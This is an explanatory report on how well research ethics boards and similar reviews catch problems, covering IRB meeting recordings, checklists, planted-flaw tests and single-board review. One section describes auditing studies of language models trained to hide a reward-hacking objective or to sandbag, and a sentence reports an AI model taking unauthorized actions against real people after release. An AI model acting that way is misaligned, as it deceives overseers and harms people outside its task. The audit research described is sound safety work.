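Few outsiders have heard boards discuss a study. For *How closely do institutional review boards follow the common rule?* (2012), Lidz, Appelbaum and colleagues recorded 20 meetings at ten leading academic medical centers between 2006 and 2009, and read the 104 applications the boards reviewed at them. For each application, they noted which relevant Common Rule criteria it didn't adequately cover, then checked whether the board raised them.

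| Criterion | Applications that left it inadequately covered | Of these, reviews in which the board didn't raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Fair selection of participants | 52 | 31 (60%) |
| Risks compared with benefits | 91 | 52 (57%) |
| Monitoring of data for safety | 59 | 32 (54%) |
| Privacy and confidentiality | 52 | 13 (25%) |
| Keeping risks low | 82 | 17 (21%) |
| Protection of vulnerable people | 55 | 7 (13%) |

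Informed consent got far more attention. It came up in 102 of the 104 reviews, and in 92 of the 104 (88%) the board questioned the consent arrangements or asked for changes.

In half of the reviews, neither the application nor the board adequately compared the study's risks with its benefits. Making that comparison is arguably a board's main job.

The imbalance probably arises because members can check a consent form line by line against a list of required elements and correct it, but have no such text to work through when judging whether a study is worth its risks. Lidz made a related point in Relias Media's *Recordings of IRB meetings show gaps in discussions*, saying that boards often take the benefit for granted and that it is really hard for them to judge whether a study will teach anyone anything. Even the attention to consent may not achieve much, since most of the consent forms in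 the older ventilator trial lacked required elements.

The recordings don't prove that audits caused the imbalance. Lidz and colleagues have no recordings from before the crackdown, and boards may always have preferred editing consent forms to weighing risks. A member who said nothing about the risks in a meeting may also have thought about them at home and found them acceptable. On the other hand, the institutions had agreed to the recordings, and people usually behave better when they know someone is listening, so the imbalance may be greater in unrecorded meetings.

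Lidz called the boards' discussions thoughtful and serious. The boards worked hard on part of the job but often didn't get to the rest. They weren't rubber-stamping in the ordinary sense, and an incomplete review like this is harder to notice than a board that does nothing.

### What boards count

A board's own statistics would probably not reveal such a gap. Nine of the 11 organizations GAO asked collected data on their performance, mostly the number of reviews, how long they took, customer satisfaction, and their own compliance with the regulations. Three tracked unexpected problems, noncompliance by researchers, or complaints from participants. One surveyed research participants.

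Ten of the 11 also audited their own processes. Nine of them checked documents, for example to see whether reviewers had used their checklists and whether consent forms had every required element. Only four sent someone to observe meetings, which would make it much easier to notice if nobody mentioned the risks.

Boards can also seek accreditation from AAHRPP, the only active accreditor. It compares an organization's policies with its standards, and visitors from similar organizations then interview the staff to check that they understand those policies. Accredited boards told GAO that accreditation helped them meet the regulations and fill gaps in the regulations. But some experts and federal officials objected that accreditation concentrates on policies and paperwork, and that accreditors don't audit meetings or decisions or talk to research participants. Officials at both oversight agencies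 said there was no evidence that accreditation improves a board's quality. Initial accreditation costs about $13,000 to $91,000, so a small institution might reasonably prefer to spend the money on another reviewer.

GAO's sample is small and not representative, but the wider research literature has the same bias. Of the 198 studies that Nicholls and colleagues collected, 147 examined administrative processes and only seven involved research participants. Sixteen discussed the quality or effectiveness of boards' decisions, but none defined either in a way that others could measure. Administrative data are easier to get because boards record when each application arrives and when it is approved, but have no record of the injuries they prevent.

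These measures can also discourage staff from questioning the substance of a review. An administrator judged on speed and complete files has little reason to ask whether anyone compared the risks with the benefits, because the question might delay the study by a week and wouldn't make the file any more complete.

### When a checklist helps

To address the gaps, Lidz proposed that the chair keep a checklist of the criteria and make sure the board had discussed and decided each one before moving on. Staff could use a carefully designed list to check privacy protections, which would leave the board more time for safety and risk.

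The best-known evidence for checklists comes from surgery. Haynes and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, introduced a 19-item list at eight hospitals around the world. The surgical team stopped before the anesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient left the room to check things such as the patient's identity and whether any sponges were missing. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients, and complications from 11% to 7%. The study had no comparison hospitals, so something else, such as the presence of researchers, may have caused part of the improvement.

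Ontario then adopted the idea across the province, and from 2010 its hospitals had to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals, before and after each hospital adopted its list. The hospitals reported using the checklist almost every time, but deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, differences that could easily be due to chance.

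Part of the explanation may be that Ontario's hospitals were safer to begin with and had less to gain. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, so the result is compatible with a modest benefit but not with anything close to the halving that Haynes and colleagues found.

The two studies also measured different things. Haynes and colleagues tracked whether teams carried out six safety steps, such as giving antibiotics on time, and the share of patients who got all six rose from 34% to 57%. Ontario's hospitals reported whether their own teams had completed the checklist. That figure would be close to 100% whether every team stopped and talked or a nurse ticked the boxes afterwards. In a commentary on the Ontario study, the surgeon Lucian Leape argued that the checklist most likely failed because staff hadn't really used it. The data can't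 show whether he was right, but his explanation would account for nearly perfect reported compliance having almost no effect.

A chair who asks aloud whether the board has weighed the risks against the benefits, and waits for an answer, is using a checklist to remind members while they can still act. If the office adds a box marked "risks reasonable" to its form to satisfy auditors, someone will tick it for every study. But even when the chair asks, a board can discuss risks and benefits for two minutes, satisfy the chair, and still get the answer badly wrong. Surgical checklists mostly avoid this problem because items such as a sponge count are either right or wrong. Lidz's proposal would probably fix forgetting, which seems to be a large part of the problem, but no controlled trial has tested it on ethics boards.

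### Forms for AI

In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began requiring each paper to include a statement on its broader impact, including its ethical aspects and future consequences for society. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) report in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* that reviewers could flag a paper for ethical concerns, and that 13 flagged papers with strong technical reviews went to a group of ethics advisers. The conference rejected four of these and accepted seven on condition that the researchers revise the impact statement or remove problematic data.

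The review clearly had consequences for those papers. For most of the others, researchers wrote the statement after finishing the research, and the conference did not reject papers solely because of it. Prunkl and colleagues warned that researchers might come to see ethics as a box to tick. Since 2021, NeurIPS has included its question about harmful impacts in a checklist that authors submit with the paper.

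A form also can't supply expertise that the person filling it in doesn't have. Prunkl and colleagues cite an experiment in which a British funding body asked applicants in nanoscience to list the environmental, health and social risks of their projects. Most listed fairly minor risks, such as laboratory safety, and none mentioned future effects on society. Some later said they had felt out of their depth. The applicants who went further had brought in specialists from other fields.

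A more recent study, *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026), examined what researchers did after a reviewer objected. It used the records of ICLR, another large AI conference, which publishes its reviews even for papers it rejects. Reviewers there can tick a box to flag a paper for ethics review, and the number of flagged papers rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. Nishi and colleagues found 1,857 flagged papers that were rejected or withdrawn, traced 446 of them to a later public version, and compared the two versions.

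| What changed in response to the ethical concern | Papers |
|---|---|
| Nothing observable | 217 (49%) |
| Mainly the wording | 153 (34%) |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 (17%) |

In the wording category, researchers changed the text of the paper but not the work itself, for example by adding a paragraph on limitations. In some of the 76 papers with real changes, researchers had removed identifying details from the data, added a safety test or obtained review by an ethics board.

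The figures probably make the flags look less effective than they are. The study leaves out researchers who dropped a project because of a flag and those whose papers were accepted at the first attempt. Flags were also unnecessary in six of the 25 cases that the team read in full, because the researchers were already doing what the reviewer wanted. But some of the 76 may have changed their methods for unrelated reasons, which would make the flags look more effective than they are.

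The full case histories suggest why so little changed. Researchers often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left them out of the next version, which went to new reviewers who didn't know about the objection. Usually only one of the three to five reviewers had raised it, so the next group could easily miss the same problem. Nishi and colleagues want conferences to make researchers disclose earlier flags, and to hold an ethics review before data collection and experiments are complete. Both changes would help reviewers consider ethical problems earlier. But only three of the 25 researchers they invited agreed to an interview, so their explanation of the researchers' motives is tentative.

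Since 2020, Canadian federal agencies have had to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use an automated system to make or support decisions about people. The form has 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it. The answers produce a score that puts the system on one of four levels, and the level determines the agency's duties. At the top two levels, for example, a human must make the final decision. The agency must also publish the results, so outsiders can dispute them.

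This is better than a statement that nobody has to act on, but the agency that wants the system also answers the questions. If it gets at least 80% of the available points for reducing risk, the assessment takes 15% off the risk score. Level three starts just above 50%, so the deduction moves a system that scores 55% down to about 47% and into level two, where a human no longer has to make the final decision. Some of the points are for having a documented process, such as one for testing data for bias. An agency can document such a process without ever finding or correcting a bias, so it may be able to reduce its duties with paperwork alone.

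California's SB 53 could lead to similar behavior in AI companies, depending on how officials check the safety reports that companies publish. An official can fairly easily confirm that a company ran the tests it listed, but would need to know a good deal about the model to judge whether they were the right tests. If the state checks only that the tests took place, companies will have good reason to hire people who are skilled at documenting tests.

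### Funding that waits for a conversation

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review also starts with a form, but filling it in isn't enough to get funding. A university institute that funds AI research releases a grant only after the researchers have finished a discussion with a faculty panel (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021, *ESR*). At least two panelists read each proposal, one from a related field and one from a different one. The review happens before the project starts, while the plans are still easy to change.

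In the first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It required a reply from all six large projects and ten of the small ones. Panelists raised risks that the researchers hadn't mentioned in 26 of the 35 small proposals. The panel eventually supported all 41.

One team wanted to build sensors that detect stress at work, and admitted that an oppressive employer might use them for surveillance. Its statement promised to take privacy seriously, which would be enough for most forms. The panel asked which features of the design would protect people. The team replied with a plan for securing its own data, which didn't deal with what might happen once a company sold the sensors. After more discussion, the researchers agreed to explain the design's privacy protections, and why they matter, in every paper from the project. The panel got much further than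 a form would have, but the result was a promise about what the papers would contain, which Nishi and colleagues might well have classed as a change in wording.

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review surveyed researchers after the first round of small grants, and 58% of respondents said the process had influenced the design of their project. Among those required to reply to the panel, the figure was 67%. These results are encouraging but weak evidence, because the survey was small and the 95% confidence interval for the 58% figure runs from 37% to 77%. Researchers from 12 of the 35 projects also didn't respond. If the process influenced none of those 12 projects, the share would be nearer 38%.

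"Influenced" can also mean very little. Interviewers spoke to 16 of the researchers, and only four could name a concrete change they had made. One of the four had made a large change, turning privacy into the project's main research question. Six said it was too early to tell, and five saw no effect. Another said the panel's comments might have made a difference, but they concerned data the team had already collected.

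Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what the researchers would have done without the review. Some had applied for the grant partly because of the review, so they were probably more interested in ethics than most. The people who designed the process also evaluated it, though they brought in outsiders for the interviews.

The program has since grown to more than 160 proposals, according to Stanford HAI (2024). Its form now includes specific questions about who could be harmed and how, along with examples. Researchers had asked for more detail because many found it hard to start from a blank page, although one worried that the statements would come to look like templates. In one case, the form's examples led a team to realize that its tool for predicting whether chemicals are toxic could help someone design a poison. The panel asked for stronger safeguards, and the team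 consulted policymakers and other scientists before coming back for more advice. The form worked as a reminder, much like the surgical checklist at its best, and it helped that the panel read the team's answer and found it inadequate.

Stanford now has 160 proposals and could replace the survey with a better test. Researchers write down their commitments before they get funding, and the program originally planned to revisit each project every year. Someone outside the program could compare those commitments with the finished work, as Nishi and colleagues did for conference papers, and count how many the researchers kept.

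## How can anyone tell whether reviewers examine what they approve?

Stanford could check whether researchers kept their promises, but that wouldn't show whether its panel would have noticed a worse project. To test that, someone has to know what is wrong with a case before the reviewers see it. Nobody knows this about ordinary applications, so most boards use the figures they already have.

The number of changes a board requests is only slightly better evidence of careful review than the number of protocols it approves. *Regulatory, scientific, and ethical issues arising from institutional activity* reports that an Italian committee gave opinions on 822 trial protocols from 2014 to 2018 and rejected 20. The share it sent back for revision rose from 21% in the first year to 57% in the last. The committee may have become more careful, but the rise may mainly reflect paperwork, since it mostly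 asked for legal and administrative changes, better information for patients, and privacy protections.

The changes that boards make may also achieve nothing. In the mid-1970s, Bradford Gray and colleagues studied boards at 61 American institutions. The boards often revised consent forms, but on average the revised forms were no more readable or complete than the originals, according to the National Academies' *Selected Studies of IRB Operations*. Boards that asked for more information or more changes were also less popular, so a board can improve its customer satisfaction score by asking for less.

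According to Kutz, GAO found in 1996 that some boards spent only one or two minutes on each review. Their turnaround times wouldn't have revealed this.

The number of complaints and injuries depends heavily on what a board reviews. A careful board that approves risky trials can see more injuries than a careless board that reviews only surveys. US officials once considered a national database of injuries and other adverse events, partly to compare boards. They dropped the idea after many commenters doubted that the measure would be valid, according to GAO.

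### Boards that received flawed protocols

Jerry Goldman and Martin Katz published an early planted-flaw test in 1982. They sent 32 boards at major American universities three protocols, each with serious ethical problems, a flawed design and an incomplete consent form. Of those boards, 22 reviewed the protocols and recorded their judgments.

Accounts of the verdicts conflict. The National Academies reports that a substantial number of boards approved the flawed designs, but Goldman and Katz's own abstract describes boards that mostly withheld approval. Either way, the boards' reasons varied. They generally objected to the consent forms but didn't consistently identify the same deficiencies.

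A board may reject a protocol that has an unsafe dose only because the consent form lacks a telephone number. It will probably approve the same dose once the researcher adds the number. Testers should therefore count a planted flaw as caught only if the reviewers name it. They should also plant flaws that reviewers clearly have a duty to find. The chair of one of the 22 boards objected that judging scientific design wasn't part of a board's job.

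Those boards had agreed to take part, so they may have read more carefully than usual. GAO avoided this problem by testing three independent boards undercover, using a fictitious surgical device meant to help women heal after an operation. The device matched several of the FDA's examples of "significant risk" devices. The investigators also invented a company, wrote a vague protocol with material from the internet, and forged a medical license and a résumé for the researcher.

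The board that approved the study asked only for minor edits, mainly a consent form at a fifth-grade reading level. The investigators had falsely claimed that the FDA had already cleared the device for sale, and the board accepted this as a reason not to assess the risk further. A quick search of the FDA's public database would have found no clearance. The board judged the device "probably very safe" on the investigators' word, without asking for the results of the animal studies mentioned in the protocol.

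Another board did ask for the animal results, which didn't exist. The third wanted the diagram on which the surgeon would record the incisions, and asked when and where the testing would happen. The investigators didn't have the expertise to make up convincing answers to these fairly ordinary questions, so they withdrew the protocol.

When investigators later interviewed the two boards, the manager of one worried that the device could cause infection or even sepsis. A member of the other board made the "riskiest thing" remark and said the board had voted unanimously to reject the protocol. Hindsight may have made both people more critical, so the questions the boards asked at the time are better evidence of how closely they read the protocol.

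None of the three boards, including the two careful ones, questioned the forged license or résumé. That counts against them only if checking a researcher's identity is part of their job.

### A review board with only a mailbox

The investigators also invented a review board, with fake officials and a mailbox for an address, and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company sent the board a protocol, seeking to add one of its clinics to a trial involving invasive surgery, and five other companies inquired. The fake board could have let the research begin at the clinic without registering with any federal agency, because the trial was privately funded and didn't involve a product that the FDA regulates. GAO turned the company away and destroyed its documents.

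HHS registered the fake board through an online form, then approved an application from the fictitious device company, which had named the board as its reviewer. Three employees handled about 600 registrations and applications a month, roughly ten each per working day. Officials told Kutz that they didn't check whether the information was true, and that more checking wouldn't be worthwhile even with more staff. HHS later stated on its website that registration is not evidence of a board's competence.

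The real board that had approved the device was Coast IRB, a Colorado company. In April 2009 it agreed to stop reviewing new FDA-regulated studies and to stop enrolling new participants in existing ones, according to the FDA's *Questions and Answers on Coast IRB April 14, 2009 Warning Letter* (2009). In its warning letter, the agency complained, among other things, that Coast had failed to determine whether risks were reasonable in relation to benefits, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *The FDA can't simply "coast" to better oversight*. The restrictions affected about 300 studies. Coast's clients lost confidence, and it closed the same month, according to PharmaTimes' *Beleaguered Coast IRB calls it a day as clients jump ship*.

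GAO's test proves that a working board, which had approved trials for major drug companies, could approve a dangerous study without examining its main risk. But one approval out of three is very little evidence about boards in general. Even if GAO had picked the boards at random, the 95% confidence interval for the share that would approve such a protocol would run from about 1% to 91%. GAO instead picked boards with relatively light paperwork, which may also have been less careful than most.

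### How many planted flaws are enough

If reviewers miss a share m of a certain kind of flaw, their chance of catching n such flaws in a row is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for m gives the 95% upper bound, the highest miss rate still reasonably compatible with a perfect score. This bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

| Planted flaws, all caught | Miss rate could still be as high as |
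|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

A single miss in 30 raises the bound to almost 15%.

One board cannot easily take 30 tests. A British committee that meets ten times a year and reviews up to four studies per meeting sees at most 40 a year. If one application in 20 were a planted test, the committee would need 15 years to collect 30 results, and many of its members would have left by then.

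Pooling results across committees is much faster. If each of the 88 committees invited to the blinded neonatal comparison got two planted applications a year, there would be 176 results after one year, enough to bring the bound below 2% if the committees caught every flaw. But the bound would apply to the committees' average, and a few that often missed flaws could have been lucky on their two tests.

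The bound also applies only to flaws like the ones planted. A test with thirty unsafe doses doesn't show whether a committee would notice that a study could expose participants' medical records. Testers need to include sound applications as well, because a committee that objects to everything will catch every flaw.

Testers can check boards' work by rereading studies the boards have already approved. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments did this with 125 protocols that federal agencies had approved and funded between 1990 and 1993. Two people read the documents for each protocol and rated their ethical concerns from 1 (none) to 5 (serious). According to the National Academies, 14% of the protocols got a 4 or 5, and all of those involved more than minimal risk.

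Rereading what reviewers approved finds the mistakes that real researchers make. But nobody knows the right answer beforehand, so a bad rating may reflect an honest disagreement about a hard case. Planted flaws are better for measuring how often reviewers miss problems, provided almost any competent reviewer would agree that they are flaws.

### What American regulators measure

American regulators do neither regularly, and even their compliance inspections became rarer. The FDA completed 195 inspections in 2010 but only 20 in 2021, when the pandemic still restricted travel. HHS's oversight office completed 15 in 2010 and none in 2021.

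An FDA inspector reads up to three protocols and up to a year of minutes. HHS's teams look at 30 to 50 studies and attend one or two meetings, which gives them a better chance of noticing a shallow discussion. According to GAO, when the FDA took formal action against boards, the most common problems were inadequate minutes and missing written procedures. SACHRP (2023), the committee that advises the US health secretary on protecting research participants, notes that inspectors are unlikely to cite a board for misjudging whether a study's risks were reasonable.

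The FDA has also found that its inspections were badly distributed. Independent boards reviewed about half of the clinical research it regulates, but made up less than 5% of the boards it chose to inspect in fiscal years 2023 and 2024. It now plans to inspect each independent board at least once every five years. Inspecting every board that often would take more than 300 inspections a year, three times the current number.

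More inspections wouldn't show whether boards protect people. In 1998 HHS's inspector general urged the agencies to discuss with boards how to measure the boards' performance. In 2023 GAO was still recommending something similar. It suggested mock protocols, which could be planted with flaws to test whether reviewers catch them. As of its latest update, in June 2024, GAO listed that recommendation as only partly addressed.

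Researchers have studied the burdens of ethics review far more than how well boards work, according to the University of Pennsylvania. In 2018 a group of researchers formed the Consortium to Advance Effective Research Ethics Oversight (AEREO) to study and improve boards' effectiveness.

SACHRP adopted a definition of a good board from Holly Fernandez Lynch, one of AEREO's founders, and colleagues. On such a board, well-trained members with the right expertise deliberate carefully and in ways that protect participants without needlessly burdening researchers. The definition is sensible, but most of it concerns who the members are and how they work, so a board could meet most of it and still miss an unsafe dose.

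The committee warned that any specific measure can lead boards to neglect whatever isn't measured, much as schools teach to the test. Unfortunately, none of the standards it analyzed involved mock protocols, which are fake applications with planted flaws. A secret test of this kind is relatively hard to game, because a board that doesn't know which application is fake can only do well by reading all of them.

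### AI models with planted defects

AI researchers have been more willing to run such tests, since they can train a defect into a model and then ask auditors to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic taught a model about errors that reward models (the automated graders that score answers during training) supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The model learned to exploit these errors and to hide that it was doing so.

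Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three that could examine the model's internal workings and training data found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model questions and read its answers, and did not find it.

Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99%, so the study shows that such audits can work but not how often. The successful teams were also helped by documents in the training data about the graders' errors. A real auditor may find no such documents when a defect arises by accident.

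*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, describes an exercise in which one group trained five models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and another group tried to identify those models but couldn't do so reliably. A little extra training on correct answers brought out the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the other models too. An auditor who treated any improvement as proof of deliberate underperformance would therefore have wrongly flagged some models, which is why a test needs sound cases as well as flawed ones.

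*AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of 56 models, enough for better statistics. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a secret political loyalty. The auditor was an AI agent, and its success varied greatly with the method used to train the behavior into the model. The agent did best with tools that use only the model's answers, which seems to contradict the Anthropic study. Human teams may make better use of a model's internal workings than this agent did.

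In all these exercises, the auditors knew they were looking for something hidden. An evaluator with a real model and 30 days has much less reason to keep looking after the standard tests find nothing. A developer could come closer to GAO's test by sending its usual outside evaluator an altered copy of a new model and telling only a referee.

Reviewing 30 altered models would take 81,000 hours at the earlier rough guess of 2,700 hours per model, or half of what 100 full-time staff can do in a year. Planting flaws in the evidence would take far less time. A referee could slip in transcripts in which the model cheats, or remove the results of a test on which the safety argument depends, and see whether the reviewers notice. This would test how well reviewers read evidence, but not how well they produce it.

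### Signs that a review mattered

In real cases, a delayed or altered release is also some evidence that reviewers examined the system. The evidence is stronger if the developer gave the evaluator a dated statement of the planned release date, users and safeguards before testing started. With such a record, outsiders could have told whether Anthropic's tests led to the safeguards on Fable 5.

Projects that researchers abandon after a board defers them also count as evidence of scrutiny. In the early 1980s, a board at an American teaching hospital considered 168 new protocols in a year and rejected none. It deferred 13, and researchers dropped four of those, according to the National Academies.

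When reviewers publish their reasons, and not only their approval, outsiders can check the decision. If Coast had published its minutes, anyone could have searched the FDA's database and found that the clearance didn't exist.

Investigators can also trace a later injury back to the review. In 2002 a man died in a Texas trial of an antipsychotic drug after 22 days of fever and other symptoms. The drug's warning label listed some of these symptoms, but the board hadn't made sure participants were told about them, according to Kutz. This is fairly clear evidence of a bad review, because the information existed when the board approved the trial.

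Other cases are harder to judge. From 2004 to 2009, a trial at 22 American sites gave premature babies either higher or lower levels of oxygen, all within accepted guidelines. Fewer babies in the lower group developed an eye disease that can cause blindness, but more of them died. In 2013 HHS's oversight office concluded that the lead site's board had approved consent forms that left out these foreseeable risks. The office then suspended its enforcement while it worked out what "foreseeable" means, and GAO reported that it was still finalizing its guidance ten years later.

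An AI developer could make such tracing easier by keeping the full record of its pre-release tests. When Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions against real people and organizations in July 2026, a month after its launch, investigators had reason to ask whether those tests had covered such behavior. If the tests had covered it, a reviewer may have seen warning signs and accepted them; otherwise, the next review needs a test for it.

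## Does one review relied on by many sites work better?

A study at twelve hospitals may have its protocol reviewed twelve times. The earlier estimate for British committees was 16 to 19 volunteer hours per study, so twelve reviews would take roughly 210 hours. A single board reviewing for all twelve hospitals could spend three times as long as usual, about 50 hours, and still save three-quarters of the total.

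In single review, many sites rely on one board's review of a study. Britain adopted it early, after a 2001 European directive required member states to give one ethics opinion on a drug trial, however many hospitals took part. In the United States, each hospital's board traditionally reviewed a study for its own patients. The National Cancer Institute set up a central board for its large treatment trials in 2001, and federal networks for neurology and stroke trials later did the same.

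The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, then required single review for most multi-site studies it pays for. The requirement took effect on January 25, 2018, according to the *NIH Single IRB Policy Evaluation Framework Report*. In 2020 the revised Common Rule extended it to most other federally funded research at more than one American site.

Company-funded trials are mostly outside both rules. In *Institutional Review Boards; Cooperative Research* (2022), the FDA proposed single review for the multi-site trials it regulates, with some exceptions. It expected to issue the final rule in January 2026, according to WCG's *Demystifying FDA Processes*. But in June, HHS's *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a plan to speed up early clinical research, stated only that the FDA "is considering rulemaking". In July, the law firm Ropes & Gray still described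 the rule as unfinished in *HHS Operation TrialBlazer and the Future of US Clinical Trial Access* (2026).

The Reagan-Udall Foundation's *The Foundation's Role in Advancing Medical Product Development in the United States* (August 2026) lists a "Single IRB Rule" under final actions. It gives no date or text for the rule, so it is weak evidence that the FDA has issued it.

### What a reliance agreement divides

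A hospital that accepts another board's review signs a reliance agreement, which divides the duties between the hospital and the board. Suppose the migraine trial from the start of this report expands to twelve hospitals. One board reads the protocol and a template consent form, weighs the risks against the benefits, and approves each hospital as it joins. It also reviews later changes and any unexpected injuries.

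Each of the other hospitals still has to check that its own researchers are qualified and have no unmanaged conflicts of interest. It must also make sure its pharmacy can handle the drug, tell the board about any state law that affects the consent form, and supervise the work. Either side can take on some duties, such as privacy paperwork, so the agreement has to assign them.

The reviewing board can suspend the trial at a hospital but has no authority over the researcher, as Green, Goodman and colleagues (2023) explain in *Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research*. If a researcher breaks the rules, the employer has to deal with it, perhaps relying on someone else's investigation.

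*The SMART IRB platform* (Cobb, Witte and colleagues, 2019) reports that institutions used to negotiate separate agreements for particular states, regions and diseases, and that the growing number of agreements became a problem. SMART IRB, which NIH has funded since 2016, offers a master agreement that an institution signs once and can use for many studies. More than 1,300 institutions have joined.

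Institutions can now arrange quickly to rely on another board's review when a study is urgent. For more than 300 COVID-19 studies, they finalized the arrangements in a median of eight days, according to Harvard Catalyst's *The Essentials of Single IRB Review*. It can take much longer when there is less urgency. Hospitals in the stroke network took more than 100 days on average to replace agreements that hadn't yet expired, although most had signed the original agreements in about a month.

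IRBshare, a scheme the University of Texas System (2013) described in a presentation, was a halfway arrangement. Boards could read each other's reviews of a study, but each still made its own decision. Researchers still had to fill in every hospital's forms, so they probably saved less time than with a single shared review.

### Whether one review is faster

INVESTED, a trial of two flu vaccines in patients with heart disease, was an early test of the SMART IRB approach. In *Transitioning to the National Institutes of Health single institutional review board model*, Vardeny, Hernandez and colleagues (2019) followed 13 sites that let another board review the trial. Those sites got approval in 81 days on average, compared with 121 days at a site that kept its own review. They enrolled their first patients after 126 days, compared with 149.

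However, only one site kept its own review, and its 121 days may reflect that hospital more than local review in general. The sites were not randomly assigned, and they reported their own figures. The published average for academic medical centers, 103 days, is probably a better comparison, which would make the time saved 22 days instead of 40. Single review also cost more than the estimates for local review, and only 47% of the people involved were satisfied with it.

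A trial of blood pressure treatment in pregnancy offers a better comparison, because 38 of its sites used their own boards and seven shared one. *Outcomes of shared institutional review board* (Martin, Allman and colleagues, 2023) reports a median approval time of 41 days with the shared board and 56 with separate ones. With so few sites sharing a board, this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.42).

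Single review can shorten the board's own work without shortening the whole process. *The efficiency of single institutional review board review* (2019) compared trials at the same six sites before and after a network for reproductive medicine adopted single review. The average time for the board's own review and approval fell from 66.7 days to 24.0, but the total time rose to 111 or 123 days. Every institution still had to approve something locally, most often the wording of the consent form.

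The Trial Innovation Network, a federally funded group with three experienced review boards, has had a similar problem. Its boards took a median of 56 to 77.5 days, depending on the year, to approve a study's main protocol and lead site, and then only 12 to 14 days to approve each additional site. But in 2021 the additional sites took a median of 95 days to submit an application after being invited to join, down from 147 days in 2018. Board review therefore made up only about an eighth of a typical additional site's wait.

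Getting the first approval can be the slowest part. In one trial of a medical device for children, the first institution took 11 months to get approval under a reliance arrangement, and later ones took about a month each, according to *Navigating the challenges of initiating pediatric device trials*. Central review isn't always quick, either. In a large American trial of aspirin doses, three networks that centralized approval for their sites took 111, 125 and 230 days, compared with a median of 199 days for the whole trial.

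Europe's experience also suggests that repeated local review cancels out the time saved by a single review. *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* reports how long centers waited for approval of an observational study of brain injury. The 16 centers in countries where one approval covered every hospital waited a median of 98 days, compared with 189 days for the 17 in countries where other hospitals' boards did their own extensive review after the first approval. But the ten centers that needed only their own board's approval waited 50 days. The countries have different rules, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of single review.

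### The extra work of coordination

Green and colleagues reported on a 2022 workshop with 63 invited participants from research institutions, review boards and government. They found that most relying institutions still did some kind of internal review, and that some of these amounted to a second full ethics review. The hospitals did this because they remained responsible for the patients, and because the ethics board's computer system was often the only place they could see what research was going on in their own buildings.

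Much of the new work falls on the lead researcher's team, which often has to carry messages between the board and every other site. Reviewing boards also have more to do. For *Stakeholder Reflections on Implementing the National Institutes of Health's Policy*, Corneli, McKenna and colleagues (2023) interviewed people who had worked under the policy and heard about a minimal-risk study with 50 sites that all wanted their own consent forms. A single change to the study could mean revising 50 documents.

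By a rough calculation, single review still saves work when there are more than four sites. Suppose separate reviews take 17.5 hours per site, the single board spends 50 hours on the protocol, and coordination takes five hours per site (a guess). For n sites, separate reviews take 17.5n hours and single review takes 50 + 5n, so the two are equal at four sites. At two sites, single review takes 60 hours instead of 35. At twelve, it takes 110 instead of 210, which saves about half the work rather than the three-quarters in the first estimate.

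The federal rules apply to studies with two or more sites. The Trial Innovation Network's boards have suggested that policymakers could raise the threshold, for example to five. Participants in the 2022 workshop also wanted exceptions for low-risk studies, which a local board can usually approve in under two weeks.

Researchers mostly approve of single review, even though many have had problems with it. In the survey *Perspectives of Researchers and Research Team Members Regarding Their Experience with sIRBs*, more than 84% agreed that NIH-funded multi-site trials benefit from it. Over 90% had experienced delays, and 47% reported more administrative work. They may value it for reasons other than speed. Some people Corneli and colleagues interviewed liked having the same protocol and consent form at every site and being able to change them everywhere at once.

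In the Harvard Catalyst interview *Streamlining Human Research Protections*, Nichelle Cobb said that nobody seemed to be collecting systematic data on whether single review saves time or money. Cobb helped develop SMART IRB, so she is not an opponent of single review. Single review has been compulsory for most NIH-funded multi-site studies since 2018. Comparing it with separate review at each site would have been much easier before then, when NIH could have assigned some studies to each system at random.

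### Agreement by having only one opinion

Single review gives every site the same decision because only one board decides. Of the 12 British committees that considered the neonatal trial, nine approved it and three rejected it. If one of them, chosen at random, had decided for the whole country, the trial would have had a one-in-four chance of being rejected at every hospital, and nobody would have known that other committees disagreed. Under separate reviews, about a quarter of the hospitals would have refused the trial, but the researchers would at least have learned that their consent procedure was controversial.

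Local committees may also resent a decision they had no part in. In the survey *Ethics review of multi-centre trials in India*, 72% of researchers and 68% of committee members expected that a decision by one designated committee could seem unilateral. The most popular option among committee members, with 32%, was a joint committee with representatives from every site, although 68% of them foresaw difficulty in arranging its meetings. Only 21% of researchers and 31% of committee members wanted to keep separate reviews. (Few of the people invited responded, so these figures are only a rough guide to opinion in India.)

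Because one study raised difficult ethical issues, an American institution held a consultation where representatives of all the relying sites could raise concerns before the board reviewed the protocol. The administrator who described this to Corneli and colleagues pointed out that it took extra time. A consultation seems worthwhile for a controversial study, especially if the board then records the objections and its reasons for accepting or rejecting them.

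### When the one reviewer is wrong

HHS states in its plan that repeated reviews create work "without any corresponding benefit to research participants". An official interviewed by Corneli and colleagues disagreed, saying that "less eyes can mean less opportunities to catch something". When 14 boards read a study, the official explained, one sometimes notices a risk that the others missed, and the news spreads to the other sites.

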